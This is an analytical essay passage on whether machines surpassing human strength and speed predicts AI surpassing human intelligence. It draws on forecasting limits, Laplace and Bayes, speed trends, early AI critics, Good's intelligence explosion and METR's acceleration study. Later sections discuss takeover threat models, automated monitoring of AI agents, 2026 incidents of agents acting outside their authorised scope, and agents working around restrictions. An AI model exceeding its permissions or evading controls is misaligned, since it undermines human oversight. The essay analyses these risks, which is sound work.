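|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 6 | 12 days |
| 0.05°C | 7 | 14 days |
| 0.01°C | 9.3 | 19 days |
| 0.0001°C | 16 | 32 days |

Making the measurements a thousand times as accurate adds only 20 days to the forecast. A forecast for a year ahead would need a starting error of less than 10⁻⁵⁴ of a degree. A more intelligent forecaster might design better instruments and equations, but each halving of the error would still add only two days. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

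The limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast is low, but it is above what people can do unaided. Someone who looks at the sky can forecast perhaps a day ahead, while computer forecasts are useful for about ten days. Machines passed unaided people long ago and have little room left to improve.

A tight limit on how well events can be forecast also doesn't always mean a tight limit on how well someone can act. Wilbur Wright couldn't predict the next gust, so he built controls that let him correct for it. Someone who can't predict a financial crisis can still keep reserves, and someone who notices one starting an hour before everyone else can sell first.

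Machines would stop at the human level only if people were already close to the best possible performance at almost every task that matters. People are far from it in chess, but nobody knows how close they are in governing a country or choosing a research question, because there is no agreed way to score the results. A sceptic could reasonably argue that much of politics, business and war is as unpredictable as the weather, and that even a very intelligent machine would have only a modest advantage there.

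## How far a record of past successes supports a prediction

On its ambitious reading, step 4 of the argument is a forecast that machines will probably surpass human intelligence, based on their record of surpassing human strength and speed. A defender of this forecast needs a way to turn a list of past successes into a probability.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out such a method in the eighteenth century. His *rule of succession* is for repeated trials that all have the same unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start, then after *n* successes and no failures,

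chance of another success = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Before any trials, the formula gives a probability of one half. One success raises the probability to two thirds, and twenty raise it to 21/22, or about 95 percent. Someone who can list twenty capacities in which machines have surpassed people might therefore claim a 95 percent chance that machines will surpass people in intelligence too.

This figure is misleading, mainly because writers choose the twenty capacities from successes such as cranes, cars and aircraft. Machines haven't surpassed people in other bodily capacities, such as healing a wound, growing from a single cell and clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. With failures included, the rule becomes (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), so adding ten failures to the twenty successes lowers the result to 21/32, or about 66 percent. There is no correct number of failures to add, because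 anyone can lengthen either list by splitting one capacity into several. The failures may also be temporary. Machines didn't surpass people at running a half-marathon on two legs until April 2026.

The successes aren't independent either. Many of them rely on the same engines, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. If the twenty capacities came from only three independent inventions, the rule would give 4/5, or 80 percent.

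Laplace's rule also assumes that the next trial belongs to the same series as the earlier ones. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is, and intelligence could belong to several. Machines have nearly always beaten humans on single measures that someone paid to improve, but they have mostly lost on abilities that require versatility. The formula gives a high probability if intelligence belongs to the first class and a low one if it belongs to the second, but it provides no way to choose between them.

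Laplace applied his rule of succession to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, then added that someone who understood why it rises should be far more confident than the rule suggests. Similarly, we can better judge whether AI will surpass the brain by asking why engines surpassed muscle than by counting the jobs that engines do.

### How far the record should change someone's mind

Bayes's theorem avoids the need for a series of similar trials. It compares how likely the record would be under each of two hypotheses:

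new odds = old odds × (probability of the record if machines will surpass human intelligence ÷ probability of the record if they won't).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with even odds that machines will one day surpass human intelligence. She thinks that machines as strong and fast as ours were 90 percent likely if this will happen, and 60 percent likely if it won't. The record is then 1.5 times as likely if it will happen, so her odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 60 percent. If she had started at 10 percent, she would end at about 14 percent.

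Other numbers would give other results, but a large ratio is hard to justify, because someone who believes that no computer can do what a brain does has no reason to doubt that a crane can lift a piano. To get from even odds to Laplace's 21/22, the record would have to be 21 times as likely if machines will surpass human intelligence as if they won't. Strong, fast machines would then have less than a 5 percent chance of existing if machines never surpass human intelligence, which hardly any sceptic believes.

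A list of successes chosen because they were successes is even weaker evidence, since a writer could compile it under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so the list barely changes the odds. The useful evidence is how often machines succeeded when people seriously tried, but few people who make the comparison count the attempts.

Machines' success at mental tasks should get a larger ratio, because many sceptics did expect computers to fail at some of them. If the person in the example thought the results in chess, mathematics and persuasion were four times as likely on the first hypothesis, her odds would rise from 3:2 to 6:1, or about 86 percent. The four is also an invented number, and a critic who thinks these tasks have little to do with general intelligence would choose one much closer to 1.

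### Infinite speed by 1982

A forecaster can also extend a trend, but the history of speed shows that this can produce badly wrong predictions. The American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine plotted the top speeds of vehicles against time and concluded in 1961 that people would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". His essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* starts with a runner at 10 miles an hour and a horse at 30. Trains went from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Aircraft went from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s. Stine noticed that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but a faster kind always followed, so the overall curve kept getting steeper.

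Unlike ordinary exponential growth, Stine's curve reached infinity, because its growth rate was itself rising. If speed doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and so on, infinitely many doublings take only 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 years. Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would build such a vehicle, but he took the curve as a sign that a great breakthrough was near.

Stine had some reason to trust the method. By his account, US Air Force officers used a similar curve in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957, and the Soviet satellite Sputnik did so that October. Kevin Kelly, retelling the story in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, emphasises that none of the necessary technology existed when the Air Force drew its curve. But in 1961, with more data, the same method predicted travel faster than light, which is impossible. The curve itself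 gave no sign of the problem, though any physicist could have pointed it out. In 1969, Apollo 10 reached about one 27,000th of the speed of light.

Stine's other curves implied that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun produces. He also thought engineers might build a computer by 1970 with as many circuits as the brain. In *PREDICTION*, a post to an internet mailing list, Sullivan (1996) reviewed these forecasts and noted that there was still no human-level AI, and that even the world chess champion was still human. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov five months later. The writer Damien Broderick (1996) replied to the post that he had recently asked Stine about the essay, and that Stine had said science fiction was *still* too conservative.

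George Whitesides, as head of the space tourism company Virgin Galactic, later drew a gentler curve on a logarithmic scale. According to The Technium's *Plateau of Progress*, vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if top speeds resumed their old tenfold increases. Kelly bets against this in the same article. Extrapolating from much the same history therefore gives infinite speed in 1982 or light speed in 2060, depending on the curve chosen.

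### Why aircraft stopped getting faster

Records for a single kind of vehicle are easier to interpret than Stine's mixture of horses, trains and rockets. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* uses a Wikipedia list that the group did not check. Until the mid-1950s, the record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour a year. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised it in one flight by as much as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. From then until 1965, the record rose by an average of 129 miles an hour a year.

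The airspeed record last rose in 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 reached 2,193 miles an hour. If it had kept rising by 129 miles an hour each year, it would now be about 8,600. Even at the slower rate of the early decades, it would be about 3,000.

Giuseppe Gabrielli and Theodore von Kármán had published a good explanation of why speed is expensive in 1950. They compared vehicles by a quantity called specific resistance:

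specific resistance = power ÷ (weight × speed).

Specific resistance is the force that pushes the vehicle divided by the vehicle's weight, because power divided by speed is force. It is also the energy needed to move each unit of weight one unit of distance. Ingenia's *What Price Speed*, an update by railway researchers at Imperial College London, gives the Boeing 747-400ER a power of about 78 megawatts while cruising at 1,020 kilometres an hour. The fully loaded aircraft weighs about 4 million newtons, so its specific resistance is about 0.07.

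In the 1950 data, resistance per unit of weight was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01 for ships, between 0.01 and 0.1 for land vehicles, and above 0.1 for aircraft. Gabrielli and von Kármán drew a line through the best vehicles at each speed, along which this resistance rises in proportion to speed. Going twice as fast therefore takes twice the energy to move each tonne one kilometre, and four times the power per tonne.

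Each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the one before. A flight of 5,600 kilometres, roughly the distance from London to New York, takes 11.2 hours at 500 kilometres an hour. Doubling the speed saves 5.6 hours, doubling it again saves 2.8, and a third doubling saves 1.4. Gabrielli and von Kármán described transport as a balance between its cost and the value of the time people spend travelling. At some speed, most passengers will stop paying to go faster.

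The supersonic airliner Concorde passed that point. It cut the Atlantic crossing to about three and a half hours, but it burned roughly as much fuel with 100 passengers as a 747 did with 400. Engineers had improved the best ships, trains and airliners enough to beat the 1950 line, but Concorde fell well short of it. Airlines retired it in 2003. Ingenia calls this probably the first time that operators successfully introduced a major advance in transport and then withdrew it for economic and environmental reasons.

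Top speeds levelled off far above the human level, with the SR-71 reaching about 79 times Usain Bolt's top speed. The plateau is good evidence against endless growth, but not evidence that machines can't surpass people. A critic who expects AI to level off as aircraft did also has to explain why it would do so at or below human intelligence, because the history of speed doesn't show where AI's plateau would be.

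It may not even show that AI will level off for the same reason. Kelly argues that computer chips kept improving for decades because engineers made them smaller, which made them faster and cheaper and reduced the energy they needed. Faster vehicles, by contrast, need more energy. According to Kelly, Gordon Moore, who first described the trend in chips, joked that an airliner that had improved like a chip would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel, but would be the size of a shoebox. AI resembles both chips and vehicles in some ways. It benefits from smaller components, but developers also build ever larger data centres, which need a great deal of power.

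### Ceilings that were too low

Experts have also expected progress to stop sooner than it did. Sunday Magazine's *325 Miles an Hour by Air Predicted* recounts a September 1923 article in The New York Times Magazine that asked how fast people would eventually travel. The airspeed record was then 236 miles an hour. Many scientists saw no limit, but others put the maximum for "present types" of aircraft at 325. George Stainforth flew at 336 six years later. The pessimists may have been right about the aircraft of 1923, but people have since flown nearly seven times as fast as their maximum.

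Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, part of a report for the US National Academy of Sciences, claims that engineers normally find their immediate problems so daunting that they mistakenly imagine a natural barrier just ahead. One of his examples was the speed of aircraft, but the last speed record was set only nine years later.

Computer chips are a better example for him. Kelly reports that IBM scientists predicted in 1978, and again in 1988, that the trend Moore had described would last only another ten years. Moore expected it to end with components 250 nanometres wide, but manufacturers passed that size in 1997. The Imperial College researchers made a similar mistake in about 2005, when they wrote that all-electric cars were still not feasible because nobody could store electricity compactly enough. They expected hydrogen to take over. Millions of people now drive electric cars, and very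 few drive hydrogen ones.

When someone predicts a ceiling or endless growth, it helps to ask what would cause it. Gabrielli and von Kármán could explain why each increase in speed would take more power. The 1923 limit applied only to a particular design, and Stine's curve had no causal explanation.

### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

A trend in speed at least measures one quantity throughout, but early critics of AI doubted that the field's successes were steps towards intelligence at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) complains in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, that some researchers counted any movement towards the final goal as progress. By that standard, he writes, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the Moon.

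Dreyfus asked whether AI researchers faced a continuum or a discontinuity. On a continuum, each gain would be harder than the last, as it is for a vehicle approaching the speed of light. With a discontinuity, they were like someone trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, and a taller tree wouldn't help. He noticed that research in game playing, problem solving and translation had started impressively on easy tasks and then stagnated.

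The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, used the term "fallacy of the first step" for the mistake of assuming that later progress will be as easy as the first success. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) explains that getting from nothing to a bad performance is usually much easier than getting from a bad performance to a good one.

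Bar-Hillel's best-known example, from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), is a sentence about a boy who finds his toy box: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claims that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. The computer would need to know about the world as well as about words. He thought it absurd to give a machine a universal encyclopedia, partly because people can infer endlessly many facts. For example, someone who knows that a room has eight chairs can infer that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven.

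Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success looks better than it is. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible translations if most of its words have more than one meaning. A program that leaves only four words with three possible meanings each has cut the number of translations to 3⁴ = 81, and so seems to have done nearly all the work. But the remaining choices are the hard ones. He thought that the last 20 percent of a problem would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few percent would stay out of reach.

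In 1967 Bar-Hillel applied the idea to chess, arguing that a program's good opening moves say little about how well it will play the rest of the game. He briefly thought he was wrong, because the AI researcher Seymour Papert had just told the same conference about a strong new program by Richard Greenblatt. Bar-Hillel later went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to play it. The program replied within about a second until he deliberately made a tenth move that no expert would recommend. It then took a minute and a half to reply and made a terrible mistake.

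Both critics were right about the next few years. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat the program Simon had helped write. American agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation by the time Dreyfus wrote. According to Asia Times (2020), drastic cuts in AI funding began six years after Bar-Hillel's paper.

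Over a longer period, sceptics have tended to be wrong about the tasks they cited. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a hostile reply to Dreyfus, Papert (1968) reports that he had argued that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough for table tennis.

| Task | Claim in the 1960s | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | No program could play even at amateur level | A program beat the world champion in 1997 |
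| Go | Needs a global intuition that digital computers lack | A program beat the top-ranked player in 2017 |
| Reading ordinary print | Possible only with very uniform type, for the foreseeable future | Reading machines for blind people went on sale in the 1970s |
| Working out which meaning fits | Beyond any imaginable program | By 2019, language models could answer about 90 percent of a set of questions that depend on similar everyday knowledge |
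| Table tennis | A computer-controlled arm would be too slow | In 2024 a robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against people of varying skill |

How the machines succeeded also matters. Dreyfus thought that a chess player first notices a promising part of the board and then works through possible moves one by one. He expected digital computers to manage only the second step. Deep Blue won mostly by doing that step, examining about 200 million positions a second. According to American Heritage, most people then decided that the match had shown only that chess could be reduced to calculation.

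The Go program AlphaGo did something closer to noticing, because its neural network picked out promising moves before the search began. Dreyfus had written that such abilities would need a different sort of computer, for which the brain was the only existing model. Neural networks are loosely based on the brain, but they run on digital chips. So he was largely right that the programs of 1965 took the wrong approach, but wrong that a different sort of computer was needed. Part of the old approach also remained useful, since AlphaGo still searched through moves.

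The objection is still a fair warning about today's successes. The Bullshit Machines, an online course about language models, describes asking Google in January 2025 what $50 an hour comes to in a year. Google's AI summary gave an average of $67,254, although 40 hours a week for 52 weeks comes to $104,000. Newer systems do well at mathematics, so that mistake is poor evidence of a limit. The poor judgement of the research agents tested in 2026 is a better candidate for Bar-Hillel's last 20 percent.

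Past failures are no safer a basis for prediction than past successes. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill recommended cutting government funding for AI. A letter in The New York Review of Books, apparently by Dreyfus, criticises him for arguing mainly that optimistic predictions had always disappointed. It points out that without a better explanation of the failures, researchers could reply that the next program might succeed. The ambitious reading of step 4 has the same weakness, except that it relies on past successes.

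In Dreyfus's comparison, a man in a tree is wrong to think that he is on his way to the Moon. People landed there four years after Dreyfus used the example, but by a different method.

### Eventually or soon

Simon correctly predicted that a computer would become the best chess player, but it took 40 years instead of the ten he forecast. Predictions that AI will surpass human intelligence often include a date, and the historical record gives much better support for the outcome than for the date.

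Laplace's rule counts successes regardless of how long each one took. Machines took centuries to far surpass people in power but only about two years in multiplication, and each counts as one success. The Bayes example doesn't include a date either, since it is only about whether machines will ever surpass people. To predict a date, a forecaster needs a measurable threshold and a rate of progress towards it, which is why Kokotajlo's comparison with flight relies on the power-to-weight ratio of engines.

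Spaceflight shows that dates are much easier to predict once the machines exist. According to the introduction to Stine's essay, Look magazine surveyed scientific opinion in early 1958, just after Sputnik, and predicted that the first person would reach orbit between 1970 and 1980. Two years later, the magazine predicted that this would happen by the end of 1961, and that a Moon landing would follow between 1967 and 1969. Both later forecasts were correct. By 1960, forecasters could study actual rockets and the programmes behind them.

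In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate when AI would reach human level by asking experts how far their fields had come in the past 20 years. If a field had covered a tenth of the distance, for instance, the rest would take 180 years at the same pace. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* reports that Hanson's answer was a century or longer. It adds that people who extrapolate this way often assume that the next tasks AI learns to do will resemble those it can already do. An influential 2013 paper on automation argued that computers could do only what a programmer could write out as a set of procedures. Within a few years, researchers were making most of their progress with systems that learned tasks from examples.

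## Whether AI surpassing people would continue the pattern or break it

Claim 5 of the argument, which is independent of the rest, is that AI surpassing people would continue the old pattern. Whether it would depends on what the pattern was. While engines became far stronger than people, people still decided what the engines were for, usually steered them, and came up with the improvements. Workers who were paid for their strength moved, often slowly and painfully, to jobs that needed skill or judgement. If all of this happened again, it would be fair to call AI the latest case of the pattern.

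### AI as electricity

The best-known defence of continuity is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it, and that its effects will take decades to arrive. A technology can be normal in this sense and still change almost every part of daily life, as electricity did.

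The essay points out that people today have much the same brains as their ancestors did before farming, but can now change the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. On this view, comparing an unaided person with an AI system is like comparing an unaided person with a crane. The fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI, since they can use its abilities. This is partly why the essay considers the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

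Narayanan and Kapoor expect work to change much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs were manual before it, and afterwards a growing share of workers operated and supervised machines. Narayanan and Kapoor think more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect this to take a long time. Narayanan's slides on the essay distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products and adapt to them. Electric power went through these stages slowly. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. In hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous,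 Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do.

The history of engines supports them on this point, because muscle did most of the world's mechanical work for centuries after stronger machines existed. Their prediction about persuasion has fared less well. They wrote that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit. In the persuasion experiments of 2026, AI raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very mild case of acting against one's interests, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, but it suggests that the canvassers were not close to the limit.

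In a follow-up from May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no level of capability at which AI would suddenly have large effects. That November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect AI to transform the world much sooner than they do. Both groups agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but that an AI able to do roughly everything people can do would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

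That is a large concession on claim 5, which is about what would happen if AI did surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that the pattern will continue largely because they expect such a system to be far away, or to arrive gradually enough for institutions to adapt.

### The last invention

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (I. J. Good, 1965) gives the classic reason to expect AI to break the pattern. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention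 people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is more concerned with who would be in charge. Like Hendrycks after him, he points to gorillas, which are stronger than people but now depend on them for survival. People use their intelligence to start, steer and stop engines that are stronger than they are, but a machine more intelligent than its owner would surpass him in the ability he needs to control it.

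Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that knowledge and tools made people powerful. They are right that brains weren't enough, since people with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without much power over nature. But gorillas couldn't have built up the same knowledge however long they had, so brains were necessary too. The disagreement is therefore about who would gather the knowledge and use the tools once AI could do both better. People would become more powerful again if AI merely added to their tools, but AI that acted for itself could gain power from tools as people did.

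Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute concerned with dangers from AI, make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because developers train an AI system rather than write its goals line by line, it may pursue something nobody intended. They add that people would have only one chance to get this right. Steam boiler failures killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and engineers learned from them how to build safer boilers, but if an AI could overpower everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

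This argument holds only if AI is better than people at most tasks, has goals that conflict with theirs, and has an advantage large enough to defeat people who are trying to stop it with the help of other machines. A large lead at chess or mathematics doesn't show how large AI's advantage would be in a conflict, where much depends on events that nobody can predict.

### A person at the chess computer

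People have worked with chess computers for long enough to show how human direction can lose its value. In 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov organised the first serious match in which both players used computers. He had beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0 in rapid games a month before. With computers they drew 3–3, probably because the machines prevented the tactical mistakes that Kasparov was good at exploiting.

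In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also used computers. They were good at deciding which program to trust in each position and which moves to examine further. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a computer could matter more than being a strong player or having a strong computer.

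The advantage didn't last, because chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one is usually wrong. Correspondence chess still allows players to use computers, and nearly every game at the top level is a draw.

Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a person overrules it in 20. If 5 of those 20 were mistakes and he corrects them all, he has also spoiled 15 good answers, so the team is right in only 80 cases. Even if he corrects every mistake he finds, at least half of the answers he overrules must be wrong, or the team will do worse than the program alone. When the program makes only one mistake in 100 cases, he has to find that one and leave almost all the other answers alone.

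Other tasks show the same effect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by about 0.23. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

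The first two rows of this table come from experiments in that collection. The third comes from a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4.

| Task | People | AI | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

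The people who identified birds knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong, but the doctors apparently didn't know when to trust it. The comparison between the doctors and the AI slightly favors the AI, because researchers wrote its instructions. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined date from 2020 to 2023, and most asked people to choose between answers. In the few that asked people to create something, such as a text or an image, combining people with AI tended to improve the results. Training or better software might also help people use AI advice well.

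Narayanan and Kapoor's "fair comparison" works better for cranes than for chess. A crane can't lift anything without an operator, so the person and the crane achieve something together, but a chess program plays just as well without a person's help. Comparing AI with people who have AI makes people look as capable as the AI even if they contribute nothing, which is the mistake that the parody about sailors and ships illustrates.

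### Choosing the destination

However, directing a machine includes choosing its goals as well as correcting its moves. A taxi passenger may be a terrible driver but still decides where the taxi goes. People could similarly leave all the work to AI while choosing the goals themselves. Many company owners already do this with managers who understand the business better than they do.

For this to work, the AI has to pursue the goal it was given, and people have to notice if it doesn't. A passenger can see when a taxi has taken her to the wrong station. A minister would find it much harder to tell whether an AI's advice on the economy was good, because the results take years to appear and depend on many other things.

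AI can also learn to decide what to do next. Anthropic compared the next steps its models chose in research sessions with the ones people had chosen. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time the following April. These are the company's own figures, and picking one step in a project that a person has set up is easier than running the project. The research agents that wrote the two rejected papers in 2026 mostly failed at the larger job. Still, the figures suggest that judgement may not remain a human speciality.

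Supervision is becoming automatic too. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, as of August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time. One monitoring system checks every action, and another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only about 50 reach a person as high-priority cases. If work does come to consist of supervising AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, other AI systems may do most of the supervising.

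Hendrycks thinks competition will push people to give up choosing goals too. A company might begin by checking everything its AI does, then stop after a year without mistakes because checking costs money. Next it might ask the AI for a whole marketing campaign instead of a single advertisement, and give it a bank account to pay for it. Rivals that kept a person in charge of each decision would be slower and more expensive. Control could pass to AI this way without anyone deciding to hand it over. Laws could slow the process, as they do for aircraft, which must still have pilots even though software does most of the flying.

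In several cases in 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope (Ghaffary mentions one in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). These may have been ordinary engineering faults. Early machines also did things their makers didn't intend, and engineers responded with safety valves and brakes. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar measures for AI, such as giving it as few permissions as possible and shutting it down automatically when something goes wrong.

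But an agent can use its problem-solving ability to find a way around a restriction, which a boiler can't do with its safety valve. The same restriction may therefore become less effective as agents become more capable, which would be a new kind of problem. The incidents fit either explanation, and it would help to know whether they become rarer or more common when a developer tests a more capable model behind the same safeguards.

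### When the machine helps with the design

Engines helped people build better engines, though no engine ever designed one. Newcomen's engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper and engines more useful. Later engines powered the tools that cut engine parts. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have feedback loops. They ask whether the feedback loop in AI research, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress keeps accelerating without more researchers or chips.

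They measure progress by how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability. If it takes half as much as before, efficiency has doubled. In their model, with researchers and chips held constant,

growth rate of efficiency is proportional to efficiency^(*E* − 1).

*E* is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. By the time efficiency has quadrupled, its growth rate will have halved if *E* stays at 0.5, or doubled if *E* stays at 1.5. Progress therefore speeds up by itself only if *E* is above 1.

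In industries from farming to computer chips, *E* has been well below 1, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the number of components on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. People kept progress going by putting ever more effort into it. AI adds a second term:

*E* = effect of past discoveries on new ones + effect of better AI on new discoveries.

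If AI does part of the research, the second term could lift the total above 1 even though ideas are getting harder to find. Good left out the first term when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if a machine designed a better machine, the next improvement could be so much harder to find that progress slowed down.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to improve the productivity of AI research for acceleration to sustain itself. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Each extra point would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since companies introduced coding agents is 9 percent per point. At that rate, a model ten points better than its predecessor would make research about 2.4 times as productive,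 but self-sustaining acceleration would require about four times.

On that estimate, AI research was not in a self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. But the 9 percent comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be wrong, and the effect appears to be growing. Two of the economists say in a METR (2026) note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

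Acceleration could also be brief or narrow. If software already runs at half its maximum speed, even a brilliant AI can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might speed up AI research, mathematics and programming, but improve more slowly at work where results are hard to check. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to orchard robots that pick the low-hanging fruit, because several experts think agents have so far found only the easy improvements.

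### Twice as fast

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. It rates each kind of work on a scale from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, but had not reached level 5 in any area. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to rate AI's own work has risks.

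The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months also shows a weakness in the argument from slow adoption. A hospital may take decades to adopt AI, but an AI company can use a new model as soon as it has trained one. The feedback loop runs inside those companies, so slow adoption by hospitals would do little to slow it.

A share of the work doesn't measure how fast models are improving, though. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress in the preceding year and a half.

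| How METR estimated the change | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR also found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the following year, but said AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

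Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it could help other companies go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its judgement more credible than a company's own announcement.

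Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, but even if it were accurate, it wouldn't conflict with a pace that has only doubled. When a project consists of several kinds of work,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work unchanged + share sped up ÷ its speed-up).

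If AI sped up half of the work on a project 12 times and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would go 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) = 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast until AI helped with the other half. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time.

Within three months, Anthropic changed its position on whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, a threshold in its safety policy. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner,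 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on observations of current models. According to a document from the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

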